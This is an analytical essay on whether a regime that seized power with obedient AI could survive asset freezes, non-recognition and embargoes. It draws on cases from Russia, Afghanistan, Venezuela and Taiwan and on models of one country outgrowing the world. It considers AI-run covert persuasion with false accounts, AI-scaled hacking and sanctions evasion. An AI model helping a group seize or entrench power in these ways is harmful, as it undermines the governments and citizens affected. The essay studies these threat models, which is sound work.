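Russia managed without its frozen assets because it did not need foreign capital. High oil and gas prices gave it a current account surplus of more than $200 billion in 2022, which means it saved far more than it invested. The freeze blocked access to past savings, but export income kept coming in. The central bank still had to raise its interest rate to 20% and limit withdrawals of foreign currency to stop a panic. It also held more than 2,000 tonnes of gold in Russia, where foreign governments could not freeze it. By the end of 2025, higher gold prices had raised the value of this gold to over $300 billion, about as much as the frozen assets, though sanctions make it harder to sell.

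### Afghanistan's frozen reserves

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, Afghanistan's central bank had about $9 billion abroad, including about $7 billion in New York. The United States froze the money in New York. In 2022 it moved half of it, $3.5 billion, to a fund in Switzerland and left the rest in New York while relatives of victims of the September 11 attacks pursued it in court.

Afghanistan lacked Russia's export income. It imported several times as much as it exported, and aid had paid for about three quarters of public spending. Most of that aid stopped as well, and output fell by about a fifth in 2021. The loss of aid probably did more harm than the freeze, but the freeze helped paralyse the banks, which rationed withdrawals. Afghanistan also relied on European printers for its banknotes, and no new ones arrived until late 2022. The United Nations flew in dollar bills to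 pay for its relief work.

The money was still out of reach in late 2026. In April, Niland was still urging the Swiss fund to put its half into the central bank (*Do Afghan lives matter?*, 2026). In October, thirty American state attorneys general asked the Supreme Court to review the case over the $3.5 billion in New York (Ariana News, *Thirty US states seek access to Afghan assets for 9/11 victims*, 2026). On 25 November, the Taliban's economy minister asked a UN envoy to help release the reserves (Pajhwok Afghan News, *Hanif urges UNAMA to help lift sanctions, release Afghanistan's frozen reserves*, 2026). The Taliban has stayed in power for five years without the reserves, and Afghanistan is one of the world's poorest countries.

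A freeze can also cover money that a regime earns later. Iran has an estimated $100 billion stuck in banks around the world, including payments for oil. After the United States and Iran signed a preliminary peace agreement in June 2026, American officials considered letting Qatar use $6 billion of that money to buy food and medicine ordered by Iran's central bank (ANI's *US contemplates working with Qatar to unfreeze funds for humanitarian spending* (2026)). Under such a plan, others would decide what Iran could buy with its own money.

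### Who pays for the AI build-out?

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and the companies increasingly rely on borrowing and selling shares instead of their earnings. Some of the largest investors are foreign. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC was one of the two lead investors when Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026. The Japanese firm SoftBank provided $30 billion of the $110 billion that OpenAI announced the same month. There seems to be no reliable figure for the foreign share of all investment in American AI.

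The United States had a current account deficit of more than $1 trillion in 2025, over three times its private AI investment. Because money is interchangeable, nobody can say whether the foreign savings that financed the deficit paid for data centres or for houses. Without those savings, Americans would have had to save more or invest less, by about 4% of output in total. A regime that cared most about AI could have protected the data centres and made the cuts elsewhere, provided it could still get the chips.

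China, by contrast, exported nearly $1.2 trillion more in goods than it imported in 2025, and it saves more than it invests. Chinese companies and the state pay for most of the country's AI, and the United States has restricted American investment in Chinese AI since January 2025. A financial blockade would deprive China of little capital, but it would do much more harm by ending China's exports, which would leave many factories without customers.

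American AI companies also depend on customers abroad. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, though foreign users may bring in a smaller share of revenue. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that growing foreign revenue makes withdrawing services commercially unattractive, but that the June 2026 export order shows a government can overrule the companies.

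They also call the companies commercially fragile, because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings. If a regime seized power in the United States and the companies lost their foreign customers, some might go bankrupt. But bankruptcy changes who owns a data centre and leaves the chips in place, so the regime could take over a bankrupt company, keep its models running and leave foreign lenders with the loss. It would have more trouble replacing the equipment later.

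Daoud reports that the Gulf has three sovereign wealth funds of nearly $1 trillion each, which governments want to use to earn steady income overseas. In theory, one such fund could pay the foreign bill for the five-gigawatt example eight times over. But much of that wealth is held in the countries that would impose the sanctions.

### Raising the money at home

If automated firms earned most of a country's income, a ruler could tax or own them, as the intelligence-curse argument expects. This would solve the shortage of saving. In the earlier example, people and the government consumed 80% of output. If machines did the work and the ruler let consumption fall to half of output, saving would rise from 20% to 50%, twice what the country had been investing. An economy that made all its own machines would then not need foreign capital. But the firms would earn the regime's own currency, which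 a foreign chipmaker has no reason to accept.

Governments have forced people to save before, through rationing, low wages and compulsory loans. In the early 1930s the Soviet Union took grain from its peasants and exported millions of tonnes of it to pay for American and German machinery, while millions of people starved. The state could turn this forced saving into machinery only because foreigners bought the grain, which a complete embargo would have prevented.

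In the early 1980s Nicolae Ceaușescu decided to free Romania from foreign lenders by repaying its debt of about $10 billion. To do so, he exported food and fuel, slashed imports, and rationed bread, heat and light. He announced the last repayment in the spring of 1989. In December crowds turned against him, the army changed sides, and soldiers shot him on Christmas Day. A ruler with obedient machines might have survived the revolt, but the import cuts had also left Romanian industry without much new foreign equipment for years.

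### Paying without dollars

Barter avoids banks altogether. Sri Lanka owed Iran $251 million for oil and agreed in 2021 to repay it with $5 million of tea a month, which would take more than four years. The usual difficulty is that each side has to want what the other has. If a regime can sell a partner $10 billion of goods but wants only $6 billion of the partner's products, they can barter only $6 billion of goods each way.

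Using the partner's currency does not remove the limit. After 2022 India paid for some of its Russian oil in rupees. In May 2023 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that billions of rupees had piled up in Indian banks and that Russia could not use them, because it did not buy enough from India. AI systems would probably be good at finding longer chains of swaps, in which India sent goods to a third country that sent machines to Russia. But each extra link would need another company willing to break sanctions and another bank or customs office willing to ignore the breach.

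Selling AI services is more promising, because they need no ships or ports and a middleman can hide where they come from. To cover the $24 billion a year in the data-centre example, a regime would need nearly twice OpenAI's 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion, though AI revenues have grown quickly since. It would have to compete with free open-weight models, which push prices down towards the cost of running them. Foreign companies would worry about spying and suddenly losing the service. The regime would also be renting out chips that its own army and ministries wanted and that it could not easily replace.

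North Korea already earns foreign currency covertly over the internet. Its programmers take remote jobs under false names, and the FBI blamed its hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. AI agents could do both on a larger scale. But cryptocurrency is harder to spend than to steal, because few turbine makers accept it and the companies that issue dollar-linked tokens can freeze them, as a bank can freeze an account.

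A friendly state with its own payment system can help a sanctioned country the most. China opened CIPS, a network for clearing payments in yuan, in 2015. It handled about 175 trillion yuan ($24 trillion) in 2024. Russia says it now settles more than 90% of its trade with China in roubles and yuan. Since China makes a wide range of goods, yuan are far more useful to a sanctioned country than rupees. But many banks on CIPS still send instructions over SWIFT, and large Chinese banks also need dollars for their other customers. That is why they held up Russian payments in 2024, even though China had never joined the sanctions.

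## What does recognition give a government, and can AI replace it?

Foreign governments and courts decide who has the legal right to use a state's gold and bank accounts abroad on its behalf. Recognition gives a ruling group that right, and makes it easier to sign treaties, borrow from international lenders and take part in the United Nations. AI could do much of a foreign ministry's work, but it cannot make other governments' decisions for them. Taiwan has prospered with very little recognition, mainly because other governments chose to keep trading with it.

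### States, governments and effective control

A coup usually puts only the rulers' position in doubt, but a breakaway region must also win acceptance as a state. A government that recognises a foreign head of state shows that it is willing to deal with that person as the state's representative, as the UK Supreme Court explained in *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”* (2021).

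Lawyers have two theories of what recognising a state does. Under the declaratory theory, a state exists once it meets certain conditions, and recognition merely acknowledges this. The Montevideo Convention of 1933 lists the usual conditions: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to deal with other states. Under the constitutive theory, an entity becomes a state in law only when other states recognise it.

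The constitutive theory has trouble with partial recognition. Many countries recognise Kosovo and many others do not, so under this theory Kosovo would be both a state and not a state. The declaratory theory has trouble with Rhodesia, whose white minority government declared independence from Britain in 1965 and ran the country for most of the next 14 years. The UN Security Council told members not to recognise the government, and none did. Most international lawyers now favour the declaratory theory, but an unrecognised entity can use few of the rights it has under that theory.

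The traditional test for recognising a government is effective control. In 1951 Britain's foreign secretary said that Britain should recognise a new regime if it controlled most of the country and seemed likely to keep doing so, whether or not ministers approved of it. People kept mistaking recognition for approval, so in 1980 Britain stopped formally recognising governments, as many other countries already had. Instead, it would decide how to deal with a new regime by asking whether its leaders could control the country "of themselves". But Britain still makes exceptions, as in July 2011, when it recognised Libya's rebel council as the government while Muammar Gaddafi still held the capital.

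Control can count even without recognition. In 1923 William Howard Taft, then chief justice of the United States, arbitrated a dispute over contracts made by Federico Tinoco, who had seized power in Costa Rica in 1917. Britain had never recognised Tinoco's government. Taft ruled that it had nevertheless been a real government, because it had controlled the country, and that its acts could bind later ones. (The British claims failed for other reasons.)

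An AI-empowered regime might do well on this test, since working courts, police and tax offices are good evidence of control. The evidence would be weaker if those institutions ran on models a foreign government could switch off.

### What follows from recognition

A recognised government has authority over the state's embassies, bank accounts and gold abroad. It can also sue in foreign courts. Governments the United States does not recognise, for example, cannot sue in American courts. A state normally keeps its immunity from lawsuits whoever runs it, but an unrecognised ruler may have no personal immunity. After American troops captured Panama's Manuel Noriega in 1990, American courts refused him head-of-state immunity because the United States had never recognised him as Panama's head of state.

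Recognition can also decide who owns goods. The UK Supreme Court describes a case in which the Soviet government had seized a company's property in Russia, and the goods later reached England. An English judge ruled for the company because Britain had not recognised the Soviet government. Britain recognised it before the appeal, and in 1921 the appeal court upheld the seizure. An unrecognised regime that confiscated foreign companies' factories could have similar trouble selling the factories' products abroad.

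A state's existing treaties normally still bind it after a coup, but other governments may all refuse to sign new ones with its new rulers. At the UN, a nine-member committee examines delegates' credentials, the papers that show who sent them, and the General Assembly has the final say. If two groups claim the same seat, the old delegation can stay for years.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank largely follow their members' views on who governs a country. In August 2021 the IMF created reserve assets worth $650 billion and divided them among its members. Venezuela's share was about $5 billion, but President Nicolás Maduro's government could not use these assets because the members did not agree on whether to recognize it.

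Each country decides which passports it will accept. In 2019 the United States accepted expired Venezuelan passports because Maduro's opponents, whom it recognised, had extended them by decree.

Airlines need permission to fly into other countries, usually under agreements between governments. Only Turkey recognises Northern Cyprus, and flights there from anywhere else have to land in Turkey first. A ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it flies, and any navy may board a ship without a nationality. The flag of a breakaway territory therefore offers little protection, though its shipowners can often register in Panama or Liberia. A country's ships keep their nationality after a coup, because the state still exists.

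### Venezuela's gold in London

The Bank of England holds about 31 tonnes of gold for Venezuela's central bank. In 2018 Maduro claimed to have won re-election in a vote that Britain considered deeply flawed. In January 2019 the opposition-led National Assembly declared its leader, Juan Guaidó, interim president of the country, and Britain recognised him on 4 February. Guaidó then appointed a board to manage the central bank's assets abroad, while Maduro's board still ran the bank in Caracas, so the Bank of England received conflicting instructions. In May 2020 Maduro's board sued for the gold, then worth about $1.95 billion.

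A judge had already asked the Foreign Office whom Britain recognised, and it had replied by quoting its statement about Guaidó. The Court of Appeal thought this reply left room for doubt, because Britain still had an ambassador in Caracas and had refused diplomatic status to Guaidó's representative in London. Britain might therefore regard Guaidó as the rightful president and Maduro as the one actually in power.

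In December 2021 the UK Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. Under the "one voice" principle, courts must accept the government's statement about whom it recognises, because the government is responsible for foreign policy. If the statement is clear, judges may not compare it with how ministers behave. Britain recognised Guaidó as Venezuela's only president, so it did not recognise Maduro, even though Guaidó's side admitted that Maduro had at least some control of the country.

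Control would have mattered if the British government had said nothing, because an English court then decides for itself whether a group is acting as a government. In 1992 a group that claimed to be Somalia's interim government asked for the money from an undelivered cargo of rice. The judge considered, among other things, how much of the country the group administered, and refused the request. A regime with firm control of its country would therefore have a good case in England if the Foreign Office stayed silent, but almost none if the Foreign Office recognised a rival.

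Guaidó never got the gold either. The Supreme Court sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether Venezuelan judgments against his appointments had any force in England. Two courts ruled that they did not, but by the second ruling, in 2023, the opposition had disbanded his interim government and Britain had stopped recognising him. His earlier appointments remained valid in England, according to *Acts by Guaidó during his interim Venezuelan presidency*, by the law firm Linklaters. But Britain now recognised neither man, and the case went back to the lower court again.

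American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and Delcy Rodríguez became interim president. In September the Financial Times reported that her government and the opposition were close to a deal to move the gold to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Under the deal, her government would gain legal control of the gold and could borrow against it but not sell it immediately. The Bank of England replied that it still needed a court order, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Venezuela seeks to transfer disputed UK gold reserves to New York* (2026).

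Rodríguez publicly demanded the gold in October (Jamaica Observer, *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold*, 2026). In late November her party announced that a British official would soon visit Caracas to discuss releasing it (El Sol de Margarita, *Venezuela recibirá a delegado de Reino Unido en los «próximos días»*, 2026). By then the gold was worth about $3.6 billion (Ruiz, *Caracas Says UK Official to Discuss Gold*, 2026). Maduro had stayed in power for nearly seven years after Britain recognised his rival, but had recovered none of the gold.

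### How Taiwan trades without recognition

Only about a dozen states recognise Taiwan, and it has no seat at the UN, the IMF or the World Bank. Yet it exported about $640 billion of goods in 2025, more than a quarter of them to China and Hong Kong, and it makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Its central bank holds around $600 billion in foreign reserves.

A government does not have to be recognised as a state to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), which is open to any "separate customs territory" that runs its own trade policy. Taiwan joined on those terms in January 2002, three weeks after China. Other members generally have to charge the same tariffs on Taiwan's goods as on one another's.

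When the United States switched its recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1979, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which restored most of the practical benefits of recognition within the United States. The act extended American laws about foreign states to Taiwan, protected Taiwan's property and its right to sue, and kept most existing agreements in force. A non-profit organisation, the American Institute in Taiwan, does the work of an embassy, and dozens of other countries have similar offices in Taipei.

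China claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force. The Taiwan Relations Act provides for sales of defensive weapons to the island, and American presidents have usually left open whether they would fight for it. That uncertainty has probably helped deter an invasion or a blockade, either of which would end Taiwan's trade regardless of its customs status.

Taiwan's chips give other countries a strong reason to preserve this arrangement, but they do not explain how it began. TSMC opened in 1987, eight years after the United States withdrew recognition, with money and technology from the Dutch company Philips. Taiwan had kept its access to foreign markets, and it used that access to build the chip industry.

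Not being recognised still has disadvantages. Taiwan cannot borrow from the IMF in a crisis, which is one reason to hold such large reserves. China also keeps it out of the UN's health and aviation agencies.

Transnistria, a poor strip of land with several hundred thousand people, has done much worse. It broke away from Moldova in the early 1990s, and no UN member recognises it, not even Russia, which has troops there and for decades supplied gas without collecting payment. To sell to the European Union, Transnistria's exporters register with the Moldovan authorities, so they depend on the state their territory left. When Russian gas stopped on 1 January 2025, homes lost their heating and most factories closed for weeks. Transnistria had been supplying most of Moldova's electricity, but this gave it little protection because Moldova could buy power elsewhere, and it replaced the lost supply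 largely with more expensive electricity from Romania.

### Could a regime that took power by force copy Taiwan?

Most governments withhold recognition from Taiwan because Beijing insists on it, but many of them still want to trade with Taiwan. Governments that refused to recognise a coup would often be trying to weaken its leaders, so they would have little reason to pass a law like the Taiwan Relations Act for them. Taiwan had been under martial law for 30 years when the United States passed that act, so democracy was not a condition. But Taiwan's government was an old American ally and had not just seized power against America's wishes.

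A regime that took over a WTO member would have that member's customs status from the start. This would give it only limited protection, because WTO rules let members restrict trade for security reasons. In 2022 the United States, the European Union and others withdrew normal tariff treatment from Russia, although it remained a member. The regime could easily open unofficial offices abroad, but only where the host government allowed them. It might also find another state to protect it, but it would then depend on that state.

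AI could most plausibly help a regime copy one part of Taiwan's position, which is having a product that others need. If the regime's AI systems designed a medicine that nobody else could make, foreign patients and doctors would press for an exception to the embargo. But Taiwan developed its chips while it could buy foreign machines, chemicals and fuel, and it still buys them. An isolated regime would have to develop its product without those imports, and before foreign companies worked out how to make it themselves.

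### Which benefits could AI supply?

AI would be most useful to a regime whose diplomats had deserted it. With it, a small staff could follow events in every capital, draft diplomatic notes and prepare lawsuits. But AI would not remove a disloyal ambassador from a UN seat that other states let him keep. Myanmar's ambassador to the UN denounced the army's coup in February 2021 and still held the seat years later.

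| Benefit | What AI could do | Who would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Control of property abroad | Trace assets and prepare court cases | Foreign governments and courts |
| New treaties | Draft texts and look for terms that both sides could accept | The other governments |
| A seat at the UN | Write speeches and help lobby delegations | The UN's member states |
| IMF and World Bank loans | Prepare accounts and reform plans | The lenders' member states |
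| Accepted passports | Check identities and detect forgeries | Each country's border authorities |
| Flights abroad | Plan routes and help control air traffic | The countries along the route |
| Shipping | Keep a ship register and find willing ports | Ports, insurers and navies |

AI could achieve more through persuasion than through paperwork, because people make the decisions in the last column. It could prepare a different argument for every member of a foreign parliament, or run thousands of false accounts to sway voters. This might win over a small, distant government with no strong view. But governments often refuse recognition because of their alliances or security, which better arguments would not change. They would also have their own AI to detect covert campaigns, and discovering one could make them more hostile.

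AI could also make some of these benefits less necessary. A country that made everything it needed would have little use for an IMF loan or a cargo flight, but its ruler would still risk arrest when travelling abroad.

### Does recognition follow power?

A strong enough regime might obtain recognition anyway. Britain recognised the Soviet government as the one in actual control in 1921 and gave it full recognition in 1924. It recognised Francisco Franco's side in the Spanish Civil War in the same two steps, in 1937 and 1939. China's Communists took power in 1949, and Britain recognised them fully the next year. They gained China's UN seat in 1971 and American recognition in 1979. Other governments eventually found it too inconvenient to ignore rulers who plainly ran a large country.

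Governments have often held power without recognition, or the reverse, sometimes for decades. The Soviet Union annexed the three Baltic states in 1940, and the United States refused to recognise the annexation for half a century, even though the Soviet Union had become a superpower. Somaliland has governed itself since 1991, for much of that time more effectively than the recognised government of Somalia has governed the rest of the country, but no UN member recognised it until Israel did in December 2025. Other governments have been recognised without holding power. More than 50 countries recognised Guaidó as Venezuela's president, though he never ran the country. A coalition that included the Khmer Rouge kept Cambodia's UN seat through the 1980s, after Vietnamese troops had driven the Khmer Rouge from the capital.

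In 2026, five years after taking Kabul, the Taliban still had no UN seat (Andisha, *A System Working*, 2026). Only Russia had formally recognised it, although China, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan had also accepted its ambassadors (Prokerala, *Taliban admin yet to gain global recognition, except from Russia*, 2026).

Many of these differences seem to arise from the problems that granting recognition would cause other governments. Recognising Somaliland offends Somalia and worries African governments that have separatists of their own. Accepting a new ruler in an existing state changes no borders, so a coup leader has a better chance of recognition than a breakaway region. Egypt's army removed the president in 2013 and Thailand's took power in 2014. Within a few years, both countries were dealing normally with most others.

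Other governments would find it harder to refuse recognition to an AI-empowered regime that had a great deal to offer or threaten, so it might not have to wait as long as China's Communists did. A group that seized power in Washington would control a permanent veto in the Security Council and the vaults and accounts where many other central banks keep their reserves. Most governments would probably have to deal with it, whether or not they formally recognized it. In a small country without that leverage, a regime's imported chips might wear out before other governments recognized it.

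## Would a regime that could manage alone still choose to trade?

A regime that could make everything it needed would usually still be better off buying some of it abroad, because its factories could spend more time on the goods they make best. How much it gained would depend on its size and on what foreigners offered. Some researchers think that a country far enough ahead in AI could outgrow all the others combined. Even in their accounts, the country usually trades until it is well ahead, and its rivals might act before then.

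### Why the better producer still gains

In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed why a country can gain from trade even if it is better at making everything. In his example, Portugal needs 80 people to make a certain amount of wine in a year and 90 to make a certain amount of cloth. England needs 120 for the same wine and 100 for the same cloth. If each country makes both, Portugal uses 170 workers and England 220. If instead Portugal makes only wine, England makes only cloth, and each makes double the amount and trades half of it to the other, both end up with the same goods, but Portugal uses only 160 workers and England 200.

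Both countries can gain from trade because they give up different amounts of wine to make cloth. To make a shipload of cloth, Portugal gives up 90/80, or about 1.13, shiploads of wine, while England gives up 100/120, or about 0.83. England therefore has a comparative advantage in cloth, meaning that it gives up less of the other good to make it. Trading a shipload of cloth for any amount of wine between 0.83 and 1.13 shiploads leaves both countries better off.

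Automation does not change this by itself. If robots made Portugal a hundred times as productive in both goods, a shipload of cloth would still take it as much work to make as 1.13 shiploads of wine, and trading wine for cloth one for one would still save it about 6% of its work.

But when a country grows much larger than its trading partners, they can soon supply only a small share of what it wants. Suppose Portugal wants 10,000 shiploads each of wine and cloth, and England can make only 100 of cloth. Even if England sold all 100 at the lowest price it would accept, Portugal would save about 29 shiploads of wine, or 0.14% of its output. A regime whose economy was far larger than the rest of the world's would gain very little from buying goods it could make itself, though it could still gain a great deal from buying a machine or mineral that it could not make or find at home.

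Ricardo's example also leaves out the danger that a supplier will stop selling. Suppose buying turbines abroad saves a regime $1 billion a year, but a sudden cutoff would cost it $20 billion. The purchases are worth the risk only if the chance of a cutoff is below 5% a year. A stockpile that halved the damage would raise the limit to 10%. A cautious regime might therefore import coffee and furniture freely, but make or stockpile the parts that keep its power stations running.

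A country can sometimes gain by restricting trade a little, if this raises the price of its exports relative to its imports. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) models two countries, one with more AI capital and easier access to credit. Moderate barriers between them raise the AI-rich country's welfare by 0.08%, mostly through this price effect. If the two countries are identical, the same barriers lower welfare in each by 0.42%. Such a small gain from moderate barriers does not justify closing the border.

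### Could one country outgrow all the others?

A regime that worries about its rivals may care more about its share of world output than about its income. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative. He asks whether the country leading in AI could come to produce nearly all the world's output, and so dominate the others without attacking anyone.

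Ordinary growth would not have this effect. If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at 3% a year, it remains eight times the size. After AGI, however, a country could turn output into more AI systems and robots, which would do more work and produce still more output. Growth might then speed up as the economy expanded. Davidson calls this superexponential growth, and acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. He illustrates it with the equation

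$$Y = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is output at the start, $t$ is the number of years, and $k$ measures how strongly size speeds up growth. At any moment, the economy grows at the rate $kY$. Take two blocs that do not trade with each other, with outputs of 60 and 40, and let $k$ be 0.001. They start out growing at 6% and 4% a year.

| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
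|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The smaller bloc follows the same path about eight years behind the larger one. At first, this lag makes the larger bloc's output only 50% bigger than the smaller bloc's. If output doubled every year, the same lag would make it more than 250 times bigger.

The equation cannot hold forever, since it makes the larger bloc's output infinite before the end of year 17. Growth would slow as the leader approached the limits of technology, and the others could then catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming new resources first, above all solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

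The argument also depends on larger economies growing faster, which fast growth alone does not guarantee. Moorhouse describes the output of Binder's automated economy as doubling roughly every year, but that rate is the same whether the economy is large or small. Two such economies with shares of 60% and 40% would keep those shares. The larger one would increase its share only if its size led to better technology, for example because it did more research or learned more from production.

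A regime might also pull ahead by investing more. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian countries could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance. Such countries may have an advantage because they can hold down consumption. In Binder's calculation, consumption nearly halves growth. If a regime with a quarter of world output grew at 0.45 a year and the rest of the world grew at 0.23, its output would exceed the rest of the world's in about five years. This assumes that both sides are already fully automated and have all the vital parts they need. Rivals that saw the regime catching up could also consume less.

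### Why half of world output matters

Countries that trade with one another can grow as if they were one large economy, so Davidson compares trading blocs instead of single countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it closed its borders while everyone else kept trading, then by his equation, with the same $k$, its share would fall from 25% to 10% in ten years. A country or bloc can shut out the others and still outgrow them only if it produces more than half of world output.

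Davidson thinks that a lead in AI could take the United States past this threshold. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 70% of the total. The same rise would give China two thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries, and its mills depended on imported cotton, so it is a poor precedent for growth without trade. The United States and its allies already produce slightly more than half of world output, though a group that seized power in Washington might lose those allies.

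An obvious objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Davidson agrees that a sudden end to trade would do great economic damage and supposes, without offering an estimate, that every country's output might fall to a third of its former level. In that case, a country that had produced 60% of world output would still produce 60%.

In Davidson's equation, an economy that was growing faster recovers sooner. Growth slows when output falls, so an economy that was growing at rate $g$ takes $2/g$ years to regain its old size. That is 33 years at 6% a year, about three years if output was doubling annually, and three weeks if it was doubling weekly. Davidson thinks a leader might gladly accept a few weeks of slower growth for lasting dominance. A regime with today's growth rates would face a much harder choice.

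The losses would probably also be unequal, since the other countries could go on trading among themselves. Suppose the regime's output falls from 60 to 20, while that of the others, which still have ASML's lithography machines and Taiwan's chip plants, falls only from 40 to 30. The regime now has 40% of the total and, by the same equation, would fall further behind. To keep its majority when the others lost a quarter of their output, it would have to lose less than half of its own.

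Davidson does not think the leader would need to stop trading suddenly. If it could credibly threaten to stop, it could bargain for terms that let it keep pulling ahead. Or, in a scenario he considers especially plausible, it could move its industries home one at a time, so that its output never fell. A regime following his argument would therefore keep trading for some time while making itself less dependent on trade.

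Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom band together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. A government can stop its own regions from splitting off in this way, but foreign countries invited to join a regime's bloc would have reason to fear that it would later shut them out too.

### Trade spreads the leader's technology

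Davidson thinks the strongest objection to his argument is technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology to others by sale, copying or theft. Copying usually takes less work than inventing, which helps explain why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. When OpenAI announced its o1 reasoning model in 2024, it published a graph showing how performance improved with more computing. Davidson thinks the announcement made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can also train their own models on the answers they buy from a leader's model, and engineers can take apart a robot or a chip to learn how it works.

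A country that leads in AI could refuse to sell AI labour to others, but this would be expensive because AI labour is worth most when it has factories and manual workers to direct. Whichever country leads, most of these are abroad. For example, American AI systems could show German workers how to build robots with machines that German firms already own, so production could start before new American factories were built.

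A simple example shows how much this access could be worth. Suppose output is the square root of AI labour times factories, $\sqrt{AK}$. A regime with 100 units of AI labour and 25 of factories produces 50. If its AI could also use 75 units of foreign factories, output would rise to 100. The regime would gain from the deal as long as the foreign owners took less than half of that output.

A single American AI supplier might keep most of the gains from trade, while German manufacturers might do better if several suppliers competed. In either case, the new robots and the machines that built the next generation would be in Germany, where the government could tax them, or seize them if relations broke down.

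Companies would want to make these deals even if the deals reduced their country's lead, because the company gets the payment while the whole country loses its advantage as know-how spreads. Davidson thinks preventing this would take a large, well-coordinated effort, which the United States is not currently set up to make. He suggests that an American-led alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian countries might make such an effort, as might a small group that has staged a coup and has obedient AI systems running the government and much of the economy.

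The second group, an AI-empowered regime, could block sales that a democratic government would find hard to stop. But by blocking them it would lose the use of foreign factories, probably when it needed them most. If it had few robots of its own, the income and equipment from trade might be worth more than a few extra months of secrecy.

### Could a small country do it?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks new technology might spread far too slowly to help the countries that are behind. Suppose AI speeds up one country's progress a hundredfold, while engineers elsewhere still need two years to take apart a new product and learn to make it. By the time they finish, the leader has made what would once have been two centuries of progress, and the copy is obsolete. Secrets would also leak less if AI systems did the research and few people knew the details.

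By the same reasoning, a six-month lead would be worth 50 years of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo concludes that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world with a long enough head start (certainly years, perhaps months), provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. He adds that an embargo might fail, depending on how much industry and raw material a robot economy needs to get started.

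Davidson replied that other countries would probably build or buy powerful AI too, and that it would speed up copying as well as invention. Kokotajlo answered that at such speeds, AI six months behind the leader's would be hopelessly uncompetitive. They disagree partly about whether the leader would sell its best AI and partly about how long its monopoly would last.

They also disagree about suppliers such as ASML. Davidson thinks ASML could refuse the leader's terms and wait a few months for a second AI company to catch up. Even very capable AI would need many months to get around ASML, because ASML built up its factories from years of its suppliers' output. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could steal ASML's data, buy the company, or outbid it for its suppliers' parts. Davidson doubts that theft would work, since such companies keep many of their secrets offline or in their employees' heads.

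The speed of physical growth matters as much as the length of the lead. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. If someone started with $1 trillion of it and doubled that every month, they would have more than everyone else within about nine months. Davidson at first expected annual doubling. At that rate, overtaking everyone else would take about nine years even if their capital didn't grow, and they would have time to build their own AI. He later came to think much faster doubling was more plausible.

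Kokotajlo used Israel as his example of a small country and first gave it a six-month lead and 5% of the world's computing power. He then decided that the United States, with more than ten times as much, would soon catch up, so he replaced this with a case he called unlikely, in which the United States simply needed six more months. In his scenario, Israel sells software, medicines and consulting to the world and spends the money on minerals and other materials. So even the boldest version of the argument relies on trade at the start, when an embargo would do the most damage.

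### RAND's model of a lasting lead

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, models when a lead in AGI lasts and when it fades. The model compares a leader with a follower by the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. In the simplest case hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has ended. With the signs slightly rearranged, the gaps then change as follows:

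$$\dot{x} = -c_x x + bz, \qquad \dot{z} = rx - c_z z$$

Here $x$ is the gap in AI quality and $z$ the gap in use, both in logarithms, and dots denote change per year. The rates $c_x$ and $c_z$ are how fast each gap would close by itself, for example because the follower copied the leader. The coefficient $b$ measures how much wider use improves AI, and $r$ measures how much better AI encourages wider use. When both closing rates are positive, the gaps shrink if $c_xc_z$ is greater than $br$ and widen if it is smaller.

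In one of Sytsma's examples, both gaps close at a rate of 0.25 a year, $b$ is 0.05 and $r$ is 0.1. The follower catches up because the product of the two closing rates, 0.0625, is greater than the product of $b$ and $r$, 0.005. In another example, both gaps close at 0.2 a year, but $b$ and $r$ are both 0.9. The leader pulls away because the product of $b$ and $r$, 0.81, is far greater than that of the closing rates, 0.04. The leader also pulls away if AI improves itself so strongly that the quality gap grows on its own, which is often called an intelligence explosion.

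A shortage of hardware slows the leader's use of AI, but does not always keep the follower from falling further behind. If the leader spends enough of its extra income on hardware, it can use more AI, learn more and earn still more. A regime under embargo might be unable to buy that hardware.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with a wide range of parameter values and head starts of between three months and two years. The gaps closed in about a fifth of them. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 62% of them, depending on the head start and how quickly investment responded. In the rest, the lead tended to grow, but so slowly that the leader was only about 30% richer after 20 years. A longer head start made a hundredfold lead more common but hardly affected how often the gaps closed.

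These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not odds for the real world. They depend especially on how often AI improves itself, which it did in 96% of the runs that ended in a hundredfold lead.

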